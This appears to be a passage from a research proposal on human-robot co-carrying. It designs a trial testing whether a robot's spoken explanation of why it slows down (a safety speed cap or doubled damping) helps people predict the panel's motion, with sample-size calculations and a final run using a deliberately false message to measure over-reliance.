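Beierling and Vollmer warn in *A Human-Centered Perspective on Interactive Robot Learning* that understanding a robot better may draw people's attention away from training it. Similarly, a worker carrying a panel with a robot might answer every question correctly after studying the display but let their end drop, so the researchers should also record the panel's tilt.

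### A trial for the panel

A trial with about 60 people could cover all four tests. Before the trial, an engineer reruns the controller to confirm that the cause given in each message is the real one. Each participant then carries the panel twice, pushing with 20 N, and it moves at 0.25 m/s both times. In one run the safety filter caps the speed, and in the other the controller has doubled the damping. A mannequin on a motorised base stays 0.75 m ahead of the arm in both runs, so participants cannot see which cause applies.

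Half the participants hear the cause. The others hear a message of the same length that doesn't name it.

| Real cause | Informed group hears | Other group hears | Distance in 4 s at 30 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed cap | "Speed limited by person ahead" | "Moving at reduced speed now" | 1.0 m |
| Doubled damping | "Resistance doubled to steady panel" | "Moving at reduced speed now" | 1.5 m |

Participants first practise a 30 N push on a force gauge. After each run, they put a marker on the floor where they expect the panel to be after four seconds if they push that hard, and rate how sure they are. A marker within 25 cm of the correct distance counts as right. The trial needs both causes because someone who always predicts "no change" would be right every time the cap was on. The messages leave out "Don't push harder" because it would give the answer away, and participants don't try the harder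 push until they have made both predictions.

The main result is the share of correct predictions in the capped run. If 40% of the uninformed group and 75% of the informed group predict correctly, 31 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the informed group reaches only 55%, the trial would need about 173 people per group for the same chance. The handover and forearm experiments had 11 and 14 people per condition, so they could reliably detect only large effects.

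Participants then push with 30 N in each condition and continue to the frame. The researchers record force, tilt, stops, skin conductance and total time, including the time the message takes. In the capped run, people who know the cause should soon push less hard. In the other run, pushing harder speeds up the panel, so less force isn't always a better result.

The informed group does one more run to test reliance on the voice. The mannequin is well out of the way and the damping has doubled, but the voice still says "Speed limited by person ahead". Participants can press a button to report a fault, as in the earlier runs. If they report the false message no more often than the true one, they are trusting the voice without checking whether anyone is there.
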